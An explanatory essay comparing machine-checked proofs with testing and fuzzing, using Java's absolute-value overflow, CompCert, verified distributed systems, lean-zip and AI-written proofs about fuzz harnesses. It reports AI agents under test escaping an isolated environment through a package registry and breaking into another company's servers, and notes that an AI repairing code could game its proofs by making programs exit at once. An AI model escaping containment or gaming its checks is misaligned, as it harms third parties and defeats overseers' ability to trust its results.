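# What proofs of security and safety can and cannot establish, compared with testing

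## What a machine-checked proof says and what a test says

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer program, or a design for one, has a stated property. A computer usually checks the proof step by step, and the result is called a machine-checked proof. Testing, which is far more common, means running the program on chosen inputs and looking at what it does. People rely on both as evidence of safety and security. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) distinguishes safety work, which mostly limits the consequences of random events, from security work, which deals with malicious actions.

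For decades, proving something about a real program took experts years, and the few programs with such proofs, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, were well known for them. Language models have made these proofs much easier to produce. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the trend but wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software". A proof always concerns specific properties of a specific object, and Keles thinks anyone who announces a proof should name both.

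The absolute-value function in Java's standard library is small enough to show what naming both involves. It takes an integer and drops the minus sign, if there is one. OpenJDK, the open-source project behind Java, implements it in one line:

`return (a < 0) ? -a : a;`

The function returns −a if a is negative and a otherwise. A specification formally states what a system must or must not do, and leaves open how the system does it. A reasonable specification for this function is that, for every a, the result is not negative and equals either a or −a.

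The real function returns a negative number for one input, despite a short proof that it never does. The proof has two cases, which cover every value of a. If a is zero or more, the function returns a, which is not negative. If a is below zero, the function returns −a, which is positive.

The proof is about mathematical integers, which have no upper or lower limit. Java's `int` type has 32 bits and holds values from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1, so the absolute value of −2³¹, which is 2³¹, does not fit. The arithmetic wraps round without warning, and the function returns −2³¹. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact* calls this "surprising, but true", and its remedy was a second function, new in Java 15, that stops with an error on that input. Error Prone's *MathAbsoluteNegative*, which describes a warning from a tool that scans Java code for likely mistakes, mentions programmers who use the original function to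 make random numbers or fingerprints positive, which very rarely gives a negative result.

The proof is still valid, but only for its model, which is a mathematical description of the program, the machine and their surroundings. That model represents integers incorrectly.

The proof attempt fails when it uses Java's integer arithmetic. OpenJML, a tool that tries to prove properties of Java code, uses this arithmetic by default and reports an error wherever an operation might overflow, that is, produce a number too large for its type. In its tutorial, the tool rejects the absolute-value function and identifies the negation as the source of the error. The proof succeeds once the programmer adds a line telling the tool to assume that the input is not −2³¹. An assumption is anything the theorem relies on without proving, and this one makes whoever calls the function responsible for avoiding that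 input. The theorem now holds for every input except the one that causes the overflow, and it is useful only to a reader who notices that exception.

The main attraction of checking proofs by machine is that nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote them. The usual tool is a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) used Lean to verify part of a system that certifies computations on a blockchain. Their paper, *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, explains that most of a proof assistant is elaborate software that helps people find proofs. A small core, called the proof checker or kernel, checks every step against the axioms and rules of the logic and rejects any bad proof the rest of the software produces.

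The trusted base is everything the proof does not cover that must still be right for the theorem to hold of the running system. Avigad and colleagues use a similar term for the kernel alone, but in the wider sense the trusted base also includes the model of the machine and, if the proof is about source code, the compiler that turns this code into instructions for the processor. In their own project, they modelled the constraints that each component of the system generates, but not the general code that gathers the components' messages in one place. The correctness of that code is an explicit assumption in their theorem.

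### All inputs and one input

A test needs no model of the machine, because it runs the program itself. Anyone who tries −2³¹ will see the fault in the absolute-value function, and a tester who knows how computers store integers will try the extreme values first. Without that knowledge, finding the fault depends on luck. Fuzzing automatically tests a program on very many generated inputs. The survey *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) notes that early fuzzers watched only for crashes, but that fuzzing can check any security rule whose violation shows up when the program runs. A fuzzer that draws a million inputs uniformly at random from the 2³² possible ones (about 4.3 billion) has about a 0.023% chance of hitting the one bad input, or about 1 in 4,300. A billion random tests would still miss it about four times out of five.

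Either method could easily have missed the fault, because the proof covered every case of a model that was slightly wrong, and the tests covered only a tiny share of the real system's cases.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, describe the difference in terms of logical form. Let Viol(P, x, s) mean that program P, run on input x for s steps, has broken its specification. Anyone can settle a single case of this by running the program for s steps. The claim that P is unsafe is then

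∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s),

or "there is an input and a number of steps that produce a violation". Logicians call this a Σ₁ statement. One example, known as a witness, proves it. In security the witness is an exploit. The claim that P is safe has the opposite form,

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s),

The claim that no input produces a violation, however long the program runs, is a Π₁ statement, so no single case can prove it. One failing input refutes it, but any finite number of passed tests settles only the cases tested.

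The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described the practical side of this much earlier, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970): "Program testing can be used to show the presence of bugs ..." People usually quote the remark without the argument before it, which is about hardware. Dijkstra's university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of them in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that establishing correctness requires looking inside the mechanism and reasoning about its structure, rather than treating it as a black box.

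The "never" is too strong if taken literally. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing every input of a function proves it correct if the set of inputs is finite. A modern computer can test all 4.3 billion inputs of the absolute-value function in well under a minute. But a function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, which would take more than 580 years to test at a billion per second. Kang and Kim concede the same point about whole machines. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so checking them all would in principle count as a proof, but nobody can do this for billions of bits. Testing amounts to proof only when the list of checked cases is known to be complete, and for real systems it practically never is.

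A finite proof can cover cases that no list can. The proof for the absolute-value function did this by sorting all integers into two groups and dealing with each group once. Programs that run for a long time need something more, and Kang and Kim describe the usual method. The prover looks for an invariant, a property that holds in every starting state, that every step of the program preserves, and that rules out a violation. Each of these three facts is about a single state or step, so the prover can establish it from the code without following any run. Mathematical induction then extends the result to runs of any length.

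A search that finds no attacks does not, in general, reliably show that a program is safe, even if the searcher is an AI system trained on every known exploit. Kang and Kim prove that for any program that proposes attacks and any rule for when to give up, there are infinitely many unsafe programs for which the search will end with "no violation found". The theorem assumes an idealized setting of unbounded memory and follows from Alan Turing's result that no procedure can tell of every program whether it will ever halt. A better searcher finds more of the faults within a given budget, but it still does not make a proof unnecessary. The theorem rules out a single method that sorts all programs correctly into safe and unsafe, but it does not rule out proving that one particular program is safe.

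Kang and Kim call a system that has only passed its tests a "lucky guesser". This harsh label follows from their definition, under which assurance either exists or does not. Passing random tests does put a statistical limit on how often a program fails in similar use. For the absolute-value function that limit would be correct, since only one input in four billion fails, which is a negligible risk when inputs are random. But that rarity may give no protection against an attacker, who looks for bad inputs instead of picking them at random.

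Keles, however, argues that a claim to have found a bug is easy to believe because a person can read, repeat and understand the bug report. A claim about all inputs is much stronger, and a mistake in a definition, the model or the prover can invalidate it.

### Where the risk goes after a proof

Kang and Kim identify four places where risk remains after someone proves a program safe: the verifier, the consistency of the theory, the mathematical definitions, and the fit between the model and the deployed system.

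The proof checker is itself a program and can have bugs. The dangerous kind is a soundness bug, which lets the checker accept a false statement. It might, for example, accept the false theorem that Java's absolute-value function never returns a negative number, even for the input −2³¹.

The theory is the system of axioms and rules that the proof uses. If it were inconsistent, it could prove anything, including false statements. For a claim of the form "no input breaks this program", the theory only needs to be consistent, as the Java function shows. Suppose a theory proved that the real 32-bit function never gives a negative result. The same theory is strong enough to work through the computation for −2³¹ and prove that the result is negative, which would be a contradiction. So a consistent theory cannot prove a false claim of this kind. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory with enough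 arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some trust has to remain. This seems the least worrying of the four places, because all the proofs in a theory share this one assumption and logicians have studied it for a century.

A more ordinary problem is that a definition or specification can be wrong. If the specification of the absolute-value function required only that the result is never negative, a function that always returns zero would satisfy it, with a flawless proof. Avigad and colleagues point out that if a library defines multiplication incorrectly, a checked proof that x times y equals y times x establishes nothing about multiplication. Only people who read the definitions can tell whether they match what was intended.

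The first proof about the Java function went wrong because its model did not match the deployed system. Kang and Kim give the example of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The people who validated the environment had treated its package registry as a channel for fetching software, but the registry OpenAI deployed could also be made to send requests of its own. Kang and Kim argue that a safety proof for the environment as its builders pictured it would have been valid but would not have prevented the escape.

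They say this fourth place is what sets security apart from mathematics, where nobody deploys anything, and that the other three can be shared across many proofs. The claim about sharing is right for the verifier and the theory, but it looks too generous for the definitions. By their own account, the definitions include the specification, and someone has to write a new specification for nearly every new system.

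In the *Notes*, Dijkstra answered the objection that proofs assume "perfect arithmetic" by stating what the proof needs from the machine. For a small division program, the proof required exact integer arithmetic between 0 and 2a, where a is the number to be divided. Programmers have often skipped that step. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported a bug in a textbook binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, even though the textbook's author, Jon Bentley, had proved the program correct and tested it. Java's own library had the same kind of bug for years. The program computes the midpoint of two positions by adding them and halving the sum, and for very long lists the sum overflows.

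Provers that model integer overflow can find such faults before anyone runs into them. In *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY*, Hiep, Maathuis and colleagues (2019) set out to verify a list structure that had been part of Java since 1998, and they chose the prover KeY because it models Java's overflow. The list keeps its length in a 32-bit integer and adds one for each new item without checking for overflow. They found that at 2³¹ items the length turns negative, and 22 of the 25 methods a Java list must offer then break. Ordinary testing was unlikely to find this fault. *STADS* (2018) observes that many fuzzers generate inputs only up to a certain size, and the smallest test that Hiep and colleagues wrote to confirm the fault needed 65 gigabytes of memory. They ran their tests on a Java installation, saw the list fail, and then proved the correctness of a repaired version that does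 not grow past the limit.

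## What happened when the same software was both proved and tested

A fair comparison of proofs and tests needs software that has had plenty of both, and several such cases now exist. In the largest case, people wrote proofs after years of fuzzing and found bugs that the fuzzing had missed. In the others, people tested software that already had a proof to see what would still break.

### From fuzz test to theorem

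Anthropic worked with Theorem, a software verification company, to produce its proofs about 123 open-source libraries. All the libraries were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software.

A library is a collection of functions for other programs to use, so a fuzzer cannot run it directly. Somebody first has to write a harness, a small program that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and feeds it to the library. In outline, a harness for a compression library might look like this:

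```
test_one_input(data):
    packed   = compress(data)
    unpacked = decompress(packed)
    assert(unpacked == data)
    return 0
```

The fuzzer records any input that crashes the harness. The `assert` line crashes the program if decompression fails to restore the original data, so the fuzzer also records inputs that cause this error.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turned each harness into a theorem. An automatic pipeline compiles the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It also builds in AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer, two checking tools that testers routinely combine with fuzzing. These stop the program when it accesses memory it should not or does something that the C language leaves undefined. A write to the wrong place might otherwise corrupt data without stopping the program. Because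 the tools turn such errors into crashes, a proof that the program never crashes rules them out as well.

The pipeline then combines the compiled program with Theorem's formal model of the processor and of a Linux process. Let B be the program, d an input, and e one way in which the surroundings might behave, including the operating system's responses and the layout of memory. The theorem has roughly this form:

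∀d ∀e (size(d) < 64 MB → B exits normally on d in e)

To exit normally, the program must finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. A program that runs forever fails this condition, although it could count as safe under Kang and Kim's definition, which only forbids violations. As Lim and colleagues describe it, the theorem does not limit how long the program may take to finish.

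The pipeline generates this entire statement from a harness that already existed for testing, so nobody has to write a new specification for each program. The theorem covers every input below 64 MB, and the number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

Claude writes the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a typical size of about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or more than 30 lines per instruction. Claude wrote about 180 million lines for all 239 harnesses. People do not need to read them. The trusted base consists of the harness, the exact wording of the theorem, the model of the processor and of Linux, the proof checker, and the computer the checker runs on. It does not include the compiler, because the proof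 is about the compiled program.

The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Lim and colleagues say the seL4 kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. This comparison slightly favors the new method, because the seL4 proof covers what the kernel does, while many of Claude's theorems cover little more than the absence of crashes. Computing costs remain a constraint, and Lim and colleagues list cheaper proof generation among the improvements the method needs before it can become routine.

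### When a proof gets stuck

A prover checking a compiled program has to show, at each memory access, that the program may use that address. If nothing earlier in the program guarantees this, the proof cannot continue. The missing guarantee is a strong hint about where to look for a bug and what kind of input might trigger it. OpenJML's warning about the Java absolute-value function was a small example.

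But a proof can also get stuck when the program is correct. The prover may not have found the right invariant, or may have run out of time. The harness may cause a crash by misusing the library, for example by reading from a file it has already closed. Or the model may allow the operating system to do something that no real one does. So a stuck proof is weaker evidence of a bug than a failed test, until somebody finds an input that makes the real program fail.

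According to EconoTimes, the project materials Anthropic is publishing include specifications for programs for which Claude could not complete a proof. Those programs may contain bugs, or they may just be hard to reason about.

When Claude found a genuine bug, it fixed the library's code. The pipeline then generated a new theorem about the changed program, and Claude proved that instead. This makes it easy to cheat, because a program that ignores its input and exits at once will never crash. The project's designers therefore penalised changes to the code and gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected. They also logged and audited every change.

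If a library needed fixing, the theorem applies only to the version with Claude's fix. Anyone still running the original version still has the bug, and the proof doesn't cover that version.

### Bugs that years of fuzzing had missed

The proof attempts exposed hundreds of bugs. The Ukrainian news report *Claude обнаружил сотни скрытых уязвимостей в ПО* lists several. In one, a counter could fall too low during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. Another was a logical error that let a program bypass a restriction on loading files. A third was a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.

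Some of the bugs appeared only with very large inputs. One needed a rare input of about 20 MB. Another, in an image decoder, needed about 64 MB of data and more than 2 GB of memory. *STADS* noted that many fuzzers never generate inputs that big. A tester could raise the size limit, but each run would take longer and the fuzzer would have far more possibilities to search.

It is less clear how much proof itself contributed. Claude had to study the code very closely to write these proofs, and a capable model that studies code closely will find bugs anyway. A proper test would give the same model the same budget and ask it only to look for bugs. A category.xyz company blog post about the Monad blockchain, *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, reports that formal verification found bugs that the best AI models had missed in the company's own trials. This is some evidence that proof itself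 helps, though it is one company's account of its own methods.

Writing a formal model can expose bugs even if nobody proves much about it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had a Claude model translate a software kit's code into Lean, and sometimes into another formal language, and got 16 sets of proposed fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, whose employer Runtime Verification does this kind of work commercially, attribute the success to the translation, which forces people and models to reason explicitly about behaviour and assumptions. They also warn that such a run does not yet establish whether the code is correct. This seems right, since a list of fixed bugs doesn't show how many remain.

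Anthropic and Theorem also ran a small experiment with seven planted bugs. Random testing missed five of them, and the proof missed none. A completed proof must catch every planted bug that violates its specification, so the proof's result mainly shows that the specification covered all seven bugs. The result for random testing is more informative because it was not guaranteed in advance, though seven bugs are too few to estimate how often random testing misses bugs in general.

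The experiment appears to have used a program separate from the 123 libraries. In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language. Claude used Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust code, to prove that the interpreter follows a formal definition of Python's behavior. The project then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated Python programs on both this interpreter and CPython, the standard one. OpenNET reports that the results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, which leaves roughly 850 that differed, and that the differences were known edge cases.

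The proof compares the interpreter with a written definition of Python, so it cannot detect an error in the definition. Tests that run the same programs on CPython can reveal such an error, because the definition is supposed to describe CPython's behavior.

### What the 239 theorems leave out

The theorems hold for programs that run on RISC-V, in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, under a model of Linux. The programs are also statically linked, so each contains its own copy of the library code it uses. Most programs in daily use break at least one of these conditions because they run on other processors, use several threads, or load shared libraries when they start. OpenNET names threads, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware as sources of risk that the proofs do not cover.

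The limit to RISC-V may not last long. On 30 October 2026, eight days after Anthropic's publication, the security firm Zellic announced a proof about a complete program for x86, the far more widely used processor family found in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026) writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that, as far as the firm knows, this is the first published proof of its kind for 64-bit x86 Linux programs that use the standard C library, and that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V. The program in Zellic's proof is also statically linked, so that restriction remains.

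The 64 MB limit on input size matters less. Lim and colleagues explain that it is just a setting, which anyone can raise by regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof.

Their main objection is that a proof about a fuzz harness covers only the way that harness uses the library. People write fuzz harnesses to push random bytes through a library quickly, and a typical one makes a fixed sequence of calls. The proof does not apply to other programs, which will use the library differently.

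Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small invented library that has functions to open a stream of data, read a piece of it, and close it. The read function mistakenly limits each request to the total length of the stream instead of the part that remains. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On a first read the whole stream remains, so the two limits are the same and the theorem is true for every input. But the function is meant for reading a stream in pieces. If another program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more, only 24 are left, but the function copies 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end.

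The objection is sound, but it applies to some harnesses more than others. The bugs Claude found include an illegal read that occurs only after a particular sequence of operations on file handles, so at least one harness must have included more than the simplest series of calls. How much a theorem covers depends on how thorough its harness is, and a figure like "123 libraries" does not measure that thoroughness.

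Lim and colleagues propose a "verification harness" that treats the input bytes as a list of instructions, such as "open, read 40, read 40, close", and carries out any sequence that the library's rules allow. A proof about all inputs then covers every program that uses the library correctly. The harness has to follow the rules because otherwise it would eventually misuse the library, for example by reading from a closed stream, and crash as a result. In their workflow, one AI agent writes a candidate harness while another states the rules about the order of calls in temporal logic, a formal language for stating which events may come before or after others. A final step combines the two.

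Attempting the proof with such a harness exposes the faulty read in the invented library. Proofs of this kind are harder because they have to cover call sequences of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls. Lim and colleagues have published verification harnesses for 29 libraries as open proof challenges.

### Fuzzing a verified compiler

The best-known test of proved software was of CompCert, a C compiler first released in 2008. Most compilers contain mistakes that occasionally make them translate a correct program into a wrong one. Xavier Leroy and colleagues proved in Rocq that any machine code produced by CompCert's main stages behaves like the program those stages were given. The proof did not originally cover the front end, which turns the programmer's text into the simpler form that the proved stages work on.

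In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared the outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler has a bug. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning, so they put much of their effort into generating programs that avoid the many things C leaves undefined. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, produced wrong code at some point.

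CompCert's bugs, however, were in different places from those in the other compilers. Six were in the unproved front end, which sometimes misapplied C's rules for converting between kinds of numbers. Two more came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one type of instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions that do not exist. The assembler, which turns instructions into their final binary form, rejected them, so no wrong program resulted. Yang and colleagues also saw CompCert crash a handful of times, but this does not contradict the theorem, which applies only when the compiler produces code.

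Testing with Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the proved stages of CompCert. The other compilers had many such bugs in their optimisers, the parts that rewrite a program to make it faster. By early 2011, Leroy had extended the proof to cover more of the front end's work, and the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith found no wrong-code bugs, despite about six years of processor time.

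This is the best evidence so far that a proof can remove bugs from working software, because the study has something like a control group. In unproved compilers, the same tool kept finding the kind of bug that the proof was supposed to exclude. The comparison is imperfect because CompCert optimises less aggressively than its large competitors, and simpler code has fewer places where bugs can occur. That difference probably does not explain a complete absence of optimiser bugs.

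Bugs continued to appear in the parts of CompCert outside the proof. Someone later found one in the parser, which had no proof at the time. It could make a variable declared in a `for` loop overwrite a global variable with the same name.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) studied a harder kind of program in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In a distributed system, several computers exchange messages and are meant to act as one reliable machine even when some of them fail. The protocols for this, such as Paxos and Raft, are notoriously easy to get wrong, which makes them attractive targets for proof. Fonseca and colleagues examined three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They reviewed the code by hand and tested it, including by fuzzing its interfaces with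 the network and the file system.

Testing revealed 16 bugs, some of them serious. Bugs crashed servers and gave clients wrong answers, and one let a client run commands of its choice on the server.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, unproved code that connects the proved protocol to the operating system. The proof assumes that this code sends messages and writes files for the protocol in a particular way, but the real code did not always do so. It failed to handle some operating system errors, so the system could lose data. Failures also occurred when messages were larger than the network allows, or when a program ran out of stack space, the memory it uses to track its function calls.

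Three bugs were in specifications. The other two were in the verification tools and were similar to soundness bugs in proof checkers. If a tool crashed or someone interrupted it, the run could end with a report that verification had succeeded.

Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the proved protocols. They had no control group as good as Csmith's, so it is hard to know how many protocol bugs the same effort would have found in comparable systems without proofs. But the proofs were meant to rule out protocol bugs, and the researchers were clearly able to find bugs.

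The 16 bugs also clustered in a small part of the trusted base, mostly where proved code meets unproved code. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that concentrates on those places, and it could detect 13 of the 16 automatically. A team with a proof and limited time for testing has good reason to start with those places.

### The lean-zip bugs and whether they count

In 2026 a team of ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, an implementation of the common compression format zlib, in Lean, and proved theorems about it. One of the main theorems is that for any data smaller than a gigabyte, and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original:

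decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The harness at the start of this section tests the same property on one input at a time.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post, describes how Claude was set to attack the program in April 2026. Claude received the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it would not learn that the code had proofs and give up early. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on compression, decompression and archive handling, and these ran the program 105,823,818 times in total. Claude also used several tools that look for memory errors or suspicious code, and wrote 48 test files modelled on known vulnerabilities in other zlib implementations.

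They found no memory errors in the Lean code, but they did find two other bugs. One is in the archive parser, which tries to reserve as much memory as a ZIP file's header states without checking the size, so a tiny file with a false size can crash the program. The other is in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. When a program requests an extremely large amount of memory, the runtime's size calculation wraps round to a small number, an integer overflow like the one in Java's absolute-value function. The program then writes past the end of the memory it reserved. The post reports that this bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and that a fix was pending.

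Neither bug contradicts a theorem. One was in the archive parser, which had no proofs, and the other was in the runtime, which the proofs assume is correct. A defender of lean-zip could fairly call the post's title misleading, since Lean never proved the whole program correct. The post also describes the code under test as purely the verified code, but later explains that nobody had proved anything about the parser.

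The reply is that people run whole programs, including the unproved parts. If someone opens a malicious archive with lean-zip, the program crashes, and knowing that the fault is in an unproved file doesn't help them. According to the post, the program's promoters presented it as verified from end to end, which a reader would naturally take to include opening an archive. On this view, the runtime bug is the more serious of the two, because every Lean program that handles arrays of bytes relies on the runtime, regardless of what has been proved about the program itself.

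The objection is right about the theorems, which nobody has refuted, and the reply is right about the program and the way people described it. The same false size in a header leads to both bugs, so a specification that required the parser to check sizes against the actual file would have blocked this route to the runtime bug as well. A theorem about the right piece of ordinary code can sometimes protect users from an unknown fault in the trusted base.

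The round-trip theorem covers data that lean-zip itself has compressed, while an attacker would send the decompressor malformed data. Other theorems cover parts of the decompressor, but the absence of memory errors on hostile input is probably due in large part to Lean's type system, which prevents many such errors in any program. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, credited the type system in its assessment of the code. So the 105 million runs are good evidence that the code is memory-safe, but much weaker evidence about what the theorems added.

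### Where the bugs lay

The table below counts the bugs that testers found in software with a proof. It leaves out CompCert's crashes and its later parser bug, as well as the bugs that Claude found in the 123 libraries, because that code had no proof yet. It also leaves out verified cryptography, although Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries. The two companies are in open dispute.

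The zeros under "proved code" are a little less impressive than they look, because when proved code misbehaves, the specification or the model is usually what was wrong, and the bug is then counted in the next column. The bug in Java's absolute-value function would be counted there. But only five of the 26 bugs are of this kind, while eighteen were in code that nobody had proved anything about.

| Software tested | Proved code | Specification or model | Unproved code | Runtime or proof tool |
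|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (Yang and colleagues) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (Fonseca and colleagues) | 0 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| lean-zip (April 2026 fuzzing) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

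## Valid proofs of the wrong property

Three of the 26 bugs in the table were in specifications written by experts. A faulty specification is easy to miss because the proof succeeds and no tool reports an error. Language models now often write the specification along with the program and the proof. Several studies from 2026 measured how well these specifications match what people wanted.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

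Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of whole numbers, and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order:

∀i ∀j (i < j → out[i] ≤ out[j])

Here i and j are positions in the output. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list has no pairs of positions that could violate the formula. The proof takes a line or two, and any proof checker will accept it.

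Requiring the output to be as long as the input does not help much, because a program given 3, 1, 2 could return 0, 0, 0. If every number in the output must also occur in the input, the program could still return 1, 1, 1. What works is to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input, so that every number v occurs equally often in both:

∀v (count(v, out) = count(v, in))

The two formulas together allow exactly one correct output for each input, but they put no limit on time or memory. A program could try every possible order of the input until it found an ascending one. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and at a billion per second the search could take 77 years. Another program could start by storing all those orders, and would run out of memory. Both programs satisfy the specification, and on a public server either would let an attacker cause an outage by submitting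 a short list.

Some specifications do not require the program to finish. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of claim, written {P} C {Q}. The precondition P defines which inputs the program C must handle, and the postcondition Q defines what must be true of the output. The claim holds if, whenever an input satisfies P and C terminates on it, the output satisfies Q. A program that runs forever therefore satisfies every such claim, which is why many verifiers also require a proof of termination.

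### Four kinds of fault

A specification can omit a property that the program needs. The sorting specification at first did not require the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Wang and colleagues give a less obvious example in which a program should return a shortest list from a collection of lists. The generated specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list in the collection, but not to come from the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], it accepts the answer [9]. The program may well be correct, but a proof that it meets this specification does not show that it returns one of the given lists.

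A specification can be too weak to rule out wrong answers. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification only requires the result to be zero or more, so the answer 0 passes for [5, 3, 7].

Sometimes people settle for a weak property because the one they want is too hard to state or prove. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) discusses proofs about leftpad, a function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given width. The proofs establish that the result has the right length under some definition of length. Users want it to have the right width on the screen, and some Hebrew text with accents does not. Proving the stronger property would involve Unicode, whose core specification has 1,243 pages. Even stating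 it is difficult, because the visible width of a text can depend on the font.

**Conditions that nothing can satisfy.** If no input satisfies P, then {P} C {Q} holds for every program C, and the proof is vacuous. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found a striking case with Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. They gave it a deliberately false step: 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right value is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. Tolmach and Klaus write out the translation:

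```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), so the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and none of them is 5. The hypothesis h is therefore impossible, and an impossible hypothesis implies any conclusion. The theorem is true, and would still be true with 52 or 1,000 in place of 51. If x were a real number, it would be about 1.46 and the theorem would be false. When Cornish and colleagues gave Kimina the correct step, with 45 in place of 51, Kimina made x a real number.

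A specification can be strong and satisfiable but still describe something other than what was intended. If someone wants file sizes in numerical order but the specification compares them as text, a program proved to meet it will put 10 before 9.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) reports subtler examples. One textbook statement is that a nonempty set of n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A model's Lean version looks like a literal translation, but Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but lacks the identity, so the Lean statement is false.

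That error is fairly harmless, because Lean would reject any attempted proof and someone would probably investigate. An altered statement is more dangerous when it is true, as with 3ˣ = 5.

### How often formal statements miss the intent

Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent based on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. The agent could search for information and read the compiler's error messages. Of its translations, 198 (87.2%) compiled, but only 131 (57.7%) both compiled and counted as faithful, meaning that two language models each graded them at least 9 out of 10. Tolmach and Klaus quote an earlier version of the study, which reported 89.5% and 60.5%.

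Three people then reviewed the 67 translations that had compiled but received lower grades, and by majority vote judged 54 wrong and 13 faithful. So the true share of faithful translations is probably a little over 60%, and nearly a quarter of the statements were translated into valid Lean with a different meaning.

Compiler feedback contributed to this. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, 45 of which counted as faithful. When it could read error messages and try again, 203 compiled and 127 counted as faithful. The feedback produced more faithful translations, but it also raised the number that compiled without counting as faithful from 9 to 76. The compiler checks only form, so a model that keeps editing until the errors stop can end up with a translation that no longer means the same as the original.

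Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 got 94.3% and 96.0% of the same statements to compile. GPT-5.2 judged their translations and rejected 54, but a closer review found real errors in only four of those. These results may overstate the models' accuracy somewhat, because language models did the review, with Opus 5.5 partly reviewing its own work, and nobody checked the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so both models may have seen them in training.

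Most such tests start from correct statements. Cornish and colleagues tested whether translators preserve mistakes, which matters when people use Lean to check a model's reasoning. They collected 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematics problems, and a language model made each one false with a small change. Eight systems translated both versions, and an automatic prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. If the prover proved the translation of a false step, the translator had "silently corrected" the mistake.

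All four systems trained specifically for translation did this often. Among them, Goedel handled correct steps best but did this most often on the three harder problem sets. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7, did it much less. They are also far larger, so the comparison cannot show that specialised training alone causes the difference, though training a system to produce provable statements could easily lead it to repair false ones.

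The test measures only whether each step keeps its truth value when translated. Cornish and colleagues point out that a system could get a perfect score by translating every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1.

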